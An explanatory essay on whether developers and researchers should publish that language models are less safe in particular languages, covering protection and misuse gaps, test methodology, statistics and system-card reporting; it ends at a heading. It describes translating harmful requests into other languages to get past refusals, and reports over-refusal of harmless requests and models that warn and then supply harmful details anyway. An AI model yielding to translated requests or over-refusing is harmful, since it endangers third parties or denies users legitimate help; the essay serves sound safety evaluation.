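# Should AI Developers and Researchers Publish That a Model Is Less Safe in Particular Languages?

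## What a language safety gap is, and what disclosing one can mean

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to decline requests for help with serious harm and to treat distressed users with care, but most of that training and subsequent testing is in English. The same model may behave less safely when someone writes to it in Hausa or Ukrainian. A *language safety gap* is a difference in how safely a model behaves in one language compared with another, usually English. Publishing the existence of a gap can warn the people at risk, but it can also show attackers where the model is weak.

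Suppose a man tells a chatbot in English that he no longer wants to live. The chatbot takes him seriously, gives him the number of a crisis line and urges him to call someone he trusts. Another man sends the same message in Ukrainian and gets a few stiff sentences of sympathy but no crisis line number. Or suppose someone asks a chatbot in English for help with building a weapon, and it refuses. The person then uses a translation program to send the same request in another language and gets an answer.

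Researchers have observed something close to both. *SPLIT* (2026) compared answers to crisis scenarios in English and Ukrainian from three models that are now old. Empathy fell substantially in Ukrainian for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, but not for DeepSeek-V3, which scored slightly higher on one measure. The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* describes a real conversation in Russian in which ChatGPT gave a suicidal woman no emergency contacts and did not recommend professional help, though a single conversation can't show whether she would have fared better in English. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 other languages. When requests that a model had handled safely in English were translated, average rates of unsafe answers ranged from 22% to 44%.

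### Protection gaps and misuse gaps

The Ukrainian speaker has run into a *protection gap*, a language safety gap in how the model treats its ordinary users. The failure harms the user himself. He did nothing to cause it and will probably never notice it, since he would have to send the same message in English and compare the replies.

Crisis responses are the clearest example of a language safety gap, but there are others. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave two models equivalent texts in English and Chinese, and the models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 rated the urgency of the same gas leak differently depending on the language of the description, whereas human raters largely agreed with each other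 whatever language they spoke. Other failures are less dramatic and harder to spot. A chatbot that infers a user's country from their language may explain the tax rules or name the welfare agency of the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes this risk for multilingual users but leaves open how much harm it does in practice.

The translated weapons request exposes a *misuse gap*, a language safety gap in refusing harmful requests. Anyone who can get a request translated can exploit it, and neither the attacker nor the victims need to speak the language. A misuse gap in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers can therefore harm people anywhere in the world, whereas a protection gap in that language affects its speakers. Most protection gaps are also of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a chatbot comforts Ukrainians badly, for example,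 doesn't help anyone steal or build anything.

Some gaps both endanger users and help people who want to harm others. If a model gives out dangerous information about drugs in Swahili, a poisoner can use the answer, and so can a teenager in despair who writes only Swahili. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that low-resource languages drew harmful content about three times as often as well-resourced ones, even when the user was not trying to get around safeguards. Gaps in handling hateful content can also cause both kinds of harm. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) covers a test associated with the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. Safeguards on the four platforms tested were markedly weaker in Persian than in English. A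 Persian speaker who asks in good faith may come away with a prejudice presented as fact, and a propagandist could generate the same text in bulk.

### How safeguards work, and why they carry over unevenly

A *safeguard* is anything that keeps a model from causing harm, and developers use several together, starting with training. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a soup recipe, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and refusals. They then have people, or other models, pick the better of two answers, and adjust the model toward the kind of answer preferred. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

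A model's behavior depends on its training and also on the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that its model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt than without them. Anthropic leaves the system prompt out when it tests replies about suicide and self-harm, to see what the training alone achieves.

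The remaining layer is a set of separate filters, often called guard models, that check the user's message or the model's reply and flag or block what looks harmful. A chat app may also show a banner with the number of a crisis line. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 variants of leading models. It found in August 2026 that, apart from the banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the models programmers access through an API. If the software that triggers the banner does not detect despair in Twi, a Twi speaker loses that protection, however well the model itself was trained.

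All of these layers depend on examples, and the examples are mostly English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. English-only safety papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and about half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. *DistressBench* (2026), a large test of crisis support with messages written by clinicians, still has only English conversations, 718 in total. Earlier research reviewed in *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found that human-feedback training in well-resourced languages, such as English, brought minimal safety improvement in other languages. Makers of guard models now advertise coverage of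 17 or even 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, much of the multilingual data behind these models is machine-translated English safety data.

A *low-resource language* has little digital text available for training and testing models, however many people speak it. The 12 Indian and South Asian languages in *IndicSafe* (2026) are all scarce in training data, though together they have over 1.2 billion speakers. Researchers also classify languages differently. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, class Hindi as low-resource, while *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI products cite in answers about mental health, puts it in a middle group. A general claim about "low-resource languages" therefore needs to name the languages it covers.

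When a model has little training text in a language, it also understands that language less well, so it can't reliably refuse harmful requests in it. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a word in a poorly covered language may break into many tokens, while an English word is often just one. Shah and colleagues measured this fragmentation for six models in 38 languages, along with how often each model favoured a reply that agreed with the user's false or harmful opinion over one that disagreed. Models favoured agreement more in languages with more tokens per word. This is a correlation, and the most fragmented languages tend to have the least training text, so fragmentation may be partly a symptom of that scarcity. Sarvam-M, whose developers trained it specially for Indian languages, showed no penalty in those languages but did far worse in ones outside its training, including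 Khmer and Lao, so language coverage seems to matter more than model size.

The same weakness also appears when models can use tools. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), eight models called an outside tool for 62% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Igbo, while their rate for harmless requests hardly changed. As a result, in Igbo they called the tool at nearly the same rate for harmful and harmless requests.

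Evaluators commonly test safety in other languages by running a list of harmful English requests through translation software. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that this drops the slang, local euphemisms and religious or political allusions by which a native speaker would recognize a request as dangerous. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their data in how much harder a given request was to handle safely in another language, although a few severe mistranslations did distort the results. This answers only part of Gaikwad's objection, because even a flawless translation of an English list omits harms that its writers never encountered.

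Harms specific to a language or culture are fairly common. Yong and colleagues cite "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult to people of Asian descent who have adopted Western ways. *IndicSafe* includes caste as its own category of abuse. *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, is based on the observation that people in Mexico hint at distress in different words from English speakers and need different sources of help. An English-language test of medical advice could easily omit a medication question from a patient with diabetes who wants to fast during Ramadan. People also write in ways that don't match any official test language. Many Indians type Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters mixed with English, and most of the models in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) scored below 50% at recognising toxic content in that form.

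English is not the safest language for every model. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested failed most often in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. A gap can also be *over-refusal*, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *IndicSafe* found that some models did this in low-resource scripts while others let unsafe answers through. Safety also depends on the kind of model. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) had Hausa speakers check medical answers from small, compressed models that a clinic in northern Nigeria could realistically run on its own machines. The researchers attributed the unsafe drift they saw in Hausa to this class of model, so patients at such a clinic may be exposed to the risks of both the language and the model.

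### Four choices within disclosure

To "disclose" a gap is to make at least four decisions, and people who argue about disclosure often have different ones in mind.

Disclosures differ in who makes them. The developer knows its safeguards best and can test them before release, but it also has a product to sell. Outside researchers can run tests with few resources. Gaikwad, working independently in Bengaluru, compared a small open model in six languages on one consumer computer in about two hours. Campaign groups also run tests, as the Persian case shows, and government institutes that evaluate AI models could disclose gaps too. Because so many people can find a gap, no single party fully controls whether it becomes known.

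Disclosures also differ in who receives them. Whoever finds a gap can tell the developer alone, a regulator, the affected community through its doctors, teachers and crisis lines, or the general public. A technical paper in English is open to everyone, but it will reach AI researchers and capable attackers long before it reaches a Hausa-speaking patient. Yong and colleagues ask for a disclaimer to users wherever a developer has not done safety training in their language.

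Whoever finds a gap must also decide how much to reveal. The least informative disclosure is that a gap exists somewhere. More detailed ones add the name of the language, the kind of harm, the size of the gap and, at most, the test items, meaning the actual requests and perhaps the model's replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes a finding that gives little detail, that safeguards outside English tended to lag slightly and that resistance to deliberate attacks was the weakest area. Migone's abstract gives rates and the number of languages, and adds that the risk concentrates in certain language families, without naming them. Transluce went much further and released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules. Sharing these is reasonable for conversations with people in crisis, since others can then check the work. It would be harder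 to justify releasing a file of dangerous requests that worked in a named language.

Timing is the last of the four. A finder can publish at once, publish only after a fix, or tell the developer first and publish after a fix or a deadline, which software security calls *coordinated disclosure*. When models change quickly, a delayed warning may come too late to help the people who used the model. Transluce found that recent models responded far better to users in obvious crisis than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had, and by then ordinary users could no longer reach those older models through the apps.

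There are three main positions in the debate. Some would publish everything, because users cannot guard against a weakness, and outsiders cannot help fix it, unless they know about it. Others would publish nothing until the developer has fixed the gap, because any detail released earlier may help attackers. Supporters of *staged disclosure* would give different audiences different amounts of detail at different times, for instance by sending the developer a full report immediately and giving users a general warning the same week.

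The yes-or-no question "should they publish?" leaves out most of these distinctions. Two people who answer it differently could still agree about both cases they have in mind, since one may be thinking of a notice that a chatbot gives poor crisis advice in Ukrainian and the other of a list of weapons requests in a language where the model complies. Even a gap that is both a protection gap and a misuse gap does not require a single answer, because a crisis line in Kyiv can learn that a chatbot fails suicidal users without seeing the requests an attacker would want.

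## How well the gaps are measured

Every choice about disclosure assumes that the gap is real. It is well established that models often behave less safely outside English. Many teams have found this with different models and prompts, and the developers' own industry body agrees. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that safety training can degrade in other languages, particularly low-resource ones. But a warning to Yoruba speakers requires evidence that one particular model is less safe in Yoruba than in English, which is much harder to establish. Some models are safer in certain other languages than in English.

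### How a test works

To measure a misuse gap, testers usually translate a list of harmful English requests, send every version to the model, and have a person or another model label each answer safe or unsafe. The *unsafe response rate* is the share of requests that get an answer labeled unsafe. The gap is the difference between the rates in two languages.

Gaikwad's small test used software to translate 100 requests from a public list, gave them to the open model Llama-3.1-8B and had a small guard model grade the answers. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Keeping them would have made Yoruba look safer for a reason unrelated to safety. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other five languages,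 an average of 9.3% across those five. That is far below the 79% in a well-known 2023 test of GPT-4.

Taken together, these answers are good evidence that the model is less safe outside English, but the evidence for any single language is weaker. For example, the test doesn't establish that the model is less safe in Tagalog. It gave five unsafe answers in Tagalog and none in English, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the model were equally safe in both languages.

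### Bad prompts and misleading refusals

Translation introduces errors even when people do it. Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, used a popular test set called MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they rated. Few of these problems were severe enough to distort the results, but in one that was, a phrase for starting a car without the key had become a phrase for warming the car up. MultiJail also contains harmless requests, which made up 45 of the 315 English prompts according to an automated rating. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details, and a model that refuses to answer it is counted as safe.

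Prompts that native speakers write from scratch avoid translation errors and can cover local harms, but they have no exact English counterpart. If a model does worse on 300 prompts by Hausa speakers than on 300 by Americans, the Hausa prompts may simply be harder. *IndicSafe* combines local content with English counterparts by starting from English prompts about South Asian harms, which native speakers translated for intent instead of word for word. Most test sets don't do this. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 test sets, found a recurring reliance on translated English prompts.

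Even a perfectly translated prompt can fail to test safety in another country. In an international test that included Cantonese, the Canadian team judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model did not understand the prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers to 18% of prompts in English and 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101's rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but the paper cautions that such a drop only counts as safety if the model understood the prompts. A model that gives an irrelevant answer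 to a harmful request in Yoruba is harmless for now, but may become dangerous when its Yoruba improves.

Over-refusal can also make a safety score misleadingly high, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models with harmful prompts and with harmless ones that closely resembled them. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never gave an unsafe answer, but it refused many of the harmless prompts in every language.

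### Who grades the answers

People who read the language well are the best graders, but they are slow and expensive, so large tests usually use another model to grade answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of how far this grading can be trusted, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with government bodies from eight other jurisdictions. The partners ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people then checked its labels.

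The automated grader and human graders disagreed about 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed about more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These errors are large compared with the gaps themselves, since results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. The automated grader also tended to err by accepting harmful answers. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway. If models do this more in one language than in another, an automated test will understate the gap.

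The human labels were imperfect too. Most languages had few annotators, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The results also come from a single run per language. Better instructions and more annotators would improve the labels, but people can still reasonably disagree about some cases, such as whether a factual description of a crime helps someone commit it.

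Automated graders sometimes fail to return a judgment. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, asked several models to judge how other models had handled unsafe prompts in those languages. Up to 70% of the judgments failed or triggered the grader's own safeguards. Testers who leave out the missing judgments may be excluding the worst answers.

Zhang and colleagues' grader, GPT-5.2, did better, agreeing with human evaluators on whether an answer was safe in 93 to 97% of cases. But the check covered only 30 answers per language, and the evaluators read machine translations for every language except Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Even if the grader matched the evaluators on all 30 answers in a language such as Javanese, its error rate there could still be about 10%.

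### What the large tests found

The Stanford study, from May 2026, tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. It ran them in 61 configurations, most of which differ only in how much randomness is allowed in the model's answers. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses in total. Repetition is useful because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, which happened more often in low-resource languages.

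GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Grok showed the opposite pattern, with an average unsafe response rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Warning Bengali speakers about Grok because "models are less safe in low-resource languages" would therefore have been a mistake. Misunderstanding explains little of the difference. The researchers found it in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, and after they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than the low-resource languages. They have no explanation for the pattern.

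Grok accounts for 16 of the 22 configurations that were least safe in English, DeepSeek for four and Claude for two. These represent far fewer than 22 models, because the same model can appear several times at different settings. The researchers repeated the test with a second set of prompts and again found 22 such configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. So whether a particular GPT model is least safe in English depends partly on the prompts.

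Zhang and colleagues used a method from exam scoring to separate the possible causes, treating models as pupils and prompts as questions. The chance of a safe answer rises with the model's general safety, adjusted for the language. It falls with the difficulty of the prompt in English, the general difficulty of the language, and a remainder specific to that prompt in that language. A large remainder means that the prompt is harder to handle safely in, for example, Swahili than its difficulty in English and the general effect of Swahili would predict. Large remainders occurred in 44% of the prompts analyzed in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other languages. Requests about theft and weapons had larger remainders than requests about discrimination. The average gap in Javanese can therefore be modest even when the gap is large for a few kinds of request.

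The rates of 22% to 44% that Migone reported in October 2026 are much higher, partly because they cover only requests that a model had handled safely in English. This isolates failures that appear when the language changes, but it excludes requests that the model handled unsafely in English and safely in translation, so the rates can't show that a model like Grok is safer in other languages. They can also be well above zero when there is no gap. If a model gave unsafe answers to a random 10% of requests in every language, it would still give unsafe answers in Hausa to 10% of the requests it had handled safely in English.

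The ranking of the models was also fragile. When Migone estimated the same quantity in three ways from the same responses, nine of the ten models changed rank. The languages that did worst were broadly the same for all models, but this may partly reflect which translations were faulty. The differences between models in which languages did worst survived every check. The study is good evidence that failures after translation are common and that models differ in which languages they fail in, but poor evidence that one model is safer than another.

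Migone's study comes from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data and tests models for clients. In a press release, Welo Data (2025) had already described a test of ten models in 79 languages, apparently with the same data, so the models are probably at least a year old. The company has a commercial interest in large gaps. Its figures may still be right, but its public leaderboard shows how selection can enlarge the gaps. Welo Data chose the leaderboard's 50 prompts to maximize the gap between English and low-resource languages, and also favored the languages with the largest gaps. Given this selection, it is unsurprising that "every model tested became less safe outside English." The test can help check whether known weak spots improve, but it exaggerates how unsafe a typical request in a typical language would be.

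*IndicSafe* tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labeled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. *IndicSafe* describes this as different safety judgments for nearly 90% of prompts.

But requiring all 12 languages to agree is a very strict standard. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label for its prompt, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. The measure also counts a safe answer in Tamil and a polite refusal in Telugu as a disagreement, though both are harmless. Grading errors lower the figure further. When bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). Given the study's mix of labels, that means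 they gave the same label to roughly three answers in four. The share of unsafe answers is more useful to users. It was 18.7% overall and close to 50% for two small older models, Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

Grok-3 had the highest share of safe answers in *IndicSafe*, but Zhang and colleagues found Grok the least safe of the five model families they tested. The two tests used different versions of Grok, prompts, labels and languages. *IndicSafe*'s comparison of models also left out answers in English, where Grok did worst in Zhang and colleagues' test at Stanford. Both results could be correct, but calling Grok "safe" or "unsafe" would leave out what each test measured.

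### Measuring protection gaps

Protection gaps are harder to grade because they seldom depend on whether the model refused. A reply to a frightened or misinformed person can be too brief, too agreeable or subtly wrong, and graders need a standard for each fault.

Shah and colleagues measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. They wrote an agreeing and a disagreeing reply in advance and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability, averaged over its tokens, so they didn't have to grade free text. Across 1.1 million such items, models favored the agreeing reply far more often in five languages nearly absent from their training, including Lao, than in well-resourced ones. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36 for Sarvam-M. It was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and drug use, as for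 harmless ones.

A major advantage of this design is that a garbled answer can't confuse the grader. But a preference between two fixed replies is only indirect evidence of what a model would write to a Lao speaker. All six models were also fairly small. The results are a strong reason to test the large consumer chatbots in Lao, but they don't show how those chatbots behave.

The Anti-Defamation League's Persian test has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it used real chatbots and free-form answers but very few questions. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that all four chatbots did worse in Persian, based on 800 answers. According to the version of this announcement on Israel National News, the researchers collected the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight prompts between 9 and 30 March 2026, during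 the Iran war. If they divided the answers evenly, they had about a dozen for each combination of chatbot, prompt and language. That is enough to see how each chatbot usually handles those eight questions, but the questions cannot represent everything a Persian speaker might ask about Jews or Israel.

Some differences require no judgment to measure, such as ChatGPT giving nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Others depend on what counts as a good answer. ADL's *Lost in Translation* opens with a question about whether American behavior toward Iran has been "Jewlike". In English the chatbot identified the word as a slur, while in Persian it discussed geopolitics. ADL notes that the Persian term is common in everyday speech, so the English version probably stands out more and is easier to flag. Leaving the slur unchallenged in Persian is still a real protection gap, but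 the two questions were not equally difficult. Because ADL campaigns on this issue, the result would be more convincing if independent Persian speakers graded the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

### Four points in one language, and in ten

Suppose a team sends a model 300 harmful prompts in English and the same 300 in language X. It finds 12 unsafe answers in English (4%) and 24 in X (8%), a gap of 4 percentage points. Another 300 prompts of the same kind would give somewhat different numbers. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in 95% of repeated tests.

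To calculate it, the team multiplies each rate by its complement, divides by 300, adds the two results and takes the square root:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 300 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 0.0193

The standard error is 1.93 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.8 points on either side, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 points. This excludes zero, so the gap would count as statistically significant in most journals, but the true gap could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The headline "Twice as dangerous in X" would be overconfident, since the same data are compatible with a rate barely higher than in English and with one almost four times as high.

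Suppose X was one of ten languages the team compared with English, and the other nine showed no clear difference. Each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference when there is no real one. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure is somewhat lower because all ten comparisons share the same English answers, but it is still far above 5%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Under this stricter standard, the interval for X runs from about −1.4 to 9.4 points. It now includes zero, so the team can no longer rule out that the model is as safe in X as in English.

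The team could test X again with new prompts. This test would need no correction because it would be a single comparison planned in advance. Alternatively, the team could use 600 prompts per language. If the rates stayed the same, the corrected interval would again be about 0.2 to 7.8.

The team may also be able to get a more precise estimate from the answers it already has. The calculation above treats the English and X answers as independent, although both sets respond to the same prompts. Suppose all 12 prompts that failed in English also failed in X, and another 12 failed only in X, so that no prompt did better in X. The corrected interval is then about 0.8 to 7.2 points, and the gap is still statistically significant after correcting for all ten comparisons. If different prompts failed in the two languages, the gap is no longer significant after that correction. Testers should therefore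 publish how many prompts failed only in English, only in X and in both, which takes one line and reveals nothing about the prompts.

These intervals don't account for grading errors. A grader that mislabels 5% of answers gets about 15 of the 300 wrong in each language, and the gap between X and English is only 12 answers. If the grader makes more mistakes in X than in English, adding prompts won't help, because it will make mistakes at the same rates in the larger test.

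### What a publishable claim must state

A false alarm can drive people away from a tool that works well for them. A Hausa speaker who gives up a decent chatbot may have no better source of medical information. The developer may use scarce native-speaker time on the wrong language, or make the model refuse more in that language, even when people ask harmless questions. Fewer people will also believe later warnings.

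False reassurance leaves people relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. It can come from a grader that overlooks harm, a test that is too small, or an *aggregate score*, an average over several languages that can hide a poor result in one of them. If the team had used only 75 prompts per language and found the same rates, the interval would have run from about −4 to 12 points. The team could then have truthfully reported that it found no significant gap, even if a serious one existed.

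To limit both errors, a claim should name the exact model version and the test date, because developers replace models quickly. It should also state whether the testers used a consumer product, with its system prompt and filters, or the bare model. In the joint test, Vij and colleagues named both models but did not say which results belonged to each. The two differed by up to 31 points in some categories in Kiswahili, so the choice of model matters a great deal to a Kenyan reader, who can't tell from the results which one to choose.

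The type of harm matters just as much. In the same test, English went against the overall pattern on privacy, doing worse than the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. "Less safe in Malay" would be too broad if the evidence covered only attempts to override the model's instructions. Readers also need to know who wrote or translated the prompts, who graded the answers and how often native speakers agreed, whether the model understood the language, and how often it refused harmless requests. The claim also needs an uncertainty interval and the number of languages tested, including those where the testers found no gap.

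An honest summary of the invented test might read: "In March 2026 we tested version 2.1 of the model, without the chat app's filters, on 300 requests about violent crime. It gave unsafe answers to 24 in X and 12 in English. Two native speakers graded every answer. X was one of ten languages we tested, and after correcting for that, we cannot rule out that the difference is due to chance." A developer could act on this, and a journalist could report it accurately, without either seeing the requests.

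## What developers publish now, and what the law asks of them

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card* that reports how they tested it and what safeguards they added, so the card is the obvious place to look for a language safety gap. Anthropic's recent cards cover seven languages but combine the results into one score. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union do not expressly require chatbot makers to publish anything more detailed.

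### One score for seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas. The requests were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but the card combines the results for all seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 96.65% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 99.20% of the time with the system prompt of the claude.ai chat site. A companion test of over-refusal on sensitive subjects also combines the seven languages, and reports rates of 0.59% through the API and 1.54% on claude.ai.

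Anthropic pools its results on suicide and self-harm in the same way. Through the API, 98.80% of replies to single messages were harmless. The model behaved appropriately throughout only 63% of longer simulated conversations, with a margin of error of 10 points. Anthropic's table for these longer conversations includes no information about language, although the higher failure rate leaves far more room for a gap in protection between languages.

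In February 2026, Anthropic had published more. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave both rates for each language:

| Language | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |

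Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers about seven times as often in English as in Arabic, though both rates were below 1%. The table has no margins of error, but the margin on the combined score implies thousands of answers per language, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the model refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic as in English. The combined figures, 99.64% harmless answers and 0.68% over-refusal, show neither difference.

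The weakest language also varied by model. Two older models in the same comparison, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, gave the most unsafe answers in Korean. A table for one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, even when the same company makes both.

By May, Anthropic had stopped publishing the tables by language, although it still tests the same seven languages. It published only combined scores for Opus 4.8, for Sonnet 5 in June, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in their September *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's (2026) online summary of Opus 5.5 reports that 95.64% of the model's answers to risky requests about disordered eating were harmless through the API, also without a breakdown by language.

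Anthropic doesn't explain the change in its discussion of the later results. One possible reason is that there was little to report, since in February Anthropic described the differences in unsafe answers between languages as minimal. That reason is weaker now, because Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the API, which leaves many more failures to divide among the languages. Part of the decline since February comes from a stricter grader, introduced for Opus 4.8, that catches moderate violations the old one often passed. Scores from before and after the switch are therefore hard to compare, but a breakdown by language is more useful now because there are more failures to compare.

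Even the February card had an important omission, because Anthropic ran the harder versions of both tests only in English. In these 140,000 prompts, harmful requests hid their purpose and harmless ones came with elaborate justifications.

Other developers differ in how they report safety by language, but some have shown that it can be done. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 charted unsafe answers and false refusals for each language, and DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared safety across 50 languages. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro had a single line on multilingual safety, which gave only the change from an earlier model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 listed knowledge scores by language but had no such table for refusals. Each company may have changed its practice since publishing these documents, as Anthropic did.

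### What an average conceals

Suppose a model gives harmless answers to 98% of harmful requests in six languages and to 86% in a seventh. Its average is

(6 × 98 + 86) / 7 ≈ 96.3%

A model that scored 96.3% in every language would have the same average, but the first model gives unsafe answers to 14% of requests in its weak language and 2% in the others. A single weak language affects the average less as more languages are tested. If the model scored 98% in 19 languages and 86% in one, its average would be 97.4%, only 0.6 points lower than without the weak language.

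An average limits how low any single language's score can be. The combined scores for Opus 4.6 match a simple average of its seven languages. If Anthropic still weights the languages equally, Sonnet 5's combined score of 96.65% means its seven languages fall short of 100% by a total of about 23 points (7 × 3.35). One language could then score as low as 77% if the other six scored 100%. For Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives 63%.

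These are limits, and the real scores are very unlikely to be so uneven. On claude.ai, where Anthropic reports 99.53% for Fable 5.1, no language could be below about 96.7%. The same model's over-refusal rate through the API was 0%, so no language could have had a higher rate. Averages are therefore most reassuring when a model almost never fails, and readers need separate results for each language more as failures become more common.

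A breakdown by subject doesn't replace one by language. Through the API, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points lower than the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the drop to requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical details anyway. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether this happened as often in French as in Hindi. A fall of 12 points in one language alone would have lowered the average by almost the same amount.

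An average also excludes untested languages. Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili are not among the seven languages Anthropic tested, so the published score would not change even if safeguards failed completely in one of them.

### Why capability gaps are easier to find

Anthropic does publish results by language for how much its models know. Its *Multilingual support* page for programmers covers 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a general knowledge test, and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. In Yoruba, Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score, Opus 5.5 reaches 96.3%, Sonnet 5.5 reaches 93.6%, and the small, fast Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%.

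A Nigerian company choosing a model for a Yoruba help line can see from this table that Haiku 5.5 would lose more of its ability than the others, but not whether it would also be less safe. The page recommends that customers test the languages they need and write each language in its native script rather than another alphabet. The second recommendation is in effect a public warning about a weakness, and a similar warning about safety could help people who type Hindi in Latin letters.

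Knowledge is easier to grade than safety, which may be one reason for the difference. A multiple-choice question has a known answer in every language, whereas a safety test needs a grader that can recognize a harmful reply in Korean. This difficulty is a good reason for caution about small differences between languages, but a weaker reason to publish only an average, because a grader that makes systematic mistakes in Korean also distorts any average that includes Korean.

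Security could also explain part of what Anthropic dropped, since an attacker might use a low refusal rate for weapons requests to choose which language to try. But it wouldn't explain why Anthropic dropped the table showing over-refusal in Arabic, which is of no use to an attacker.

There is also a commercial reason. Of the 56 scores for languages other than English on Anthropic's page, 53 are above 95%, and the most capable model does best in every language, so the table helps sell the models. A safety table with one poor result would be more likely to produce a bad headline. Commercial caution fits the disappearance of both tables better than security does, but someone may have cut them from the September card, which is over 200 pages long, because they seemed unimportant.

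### What "evaluated in Hausa" can mean

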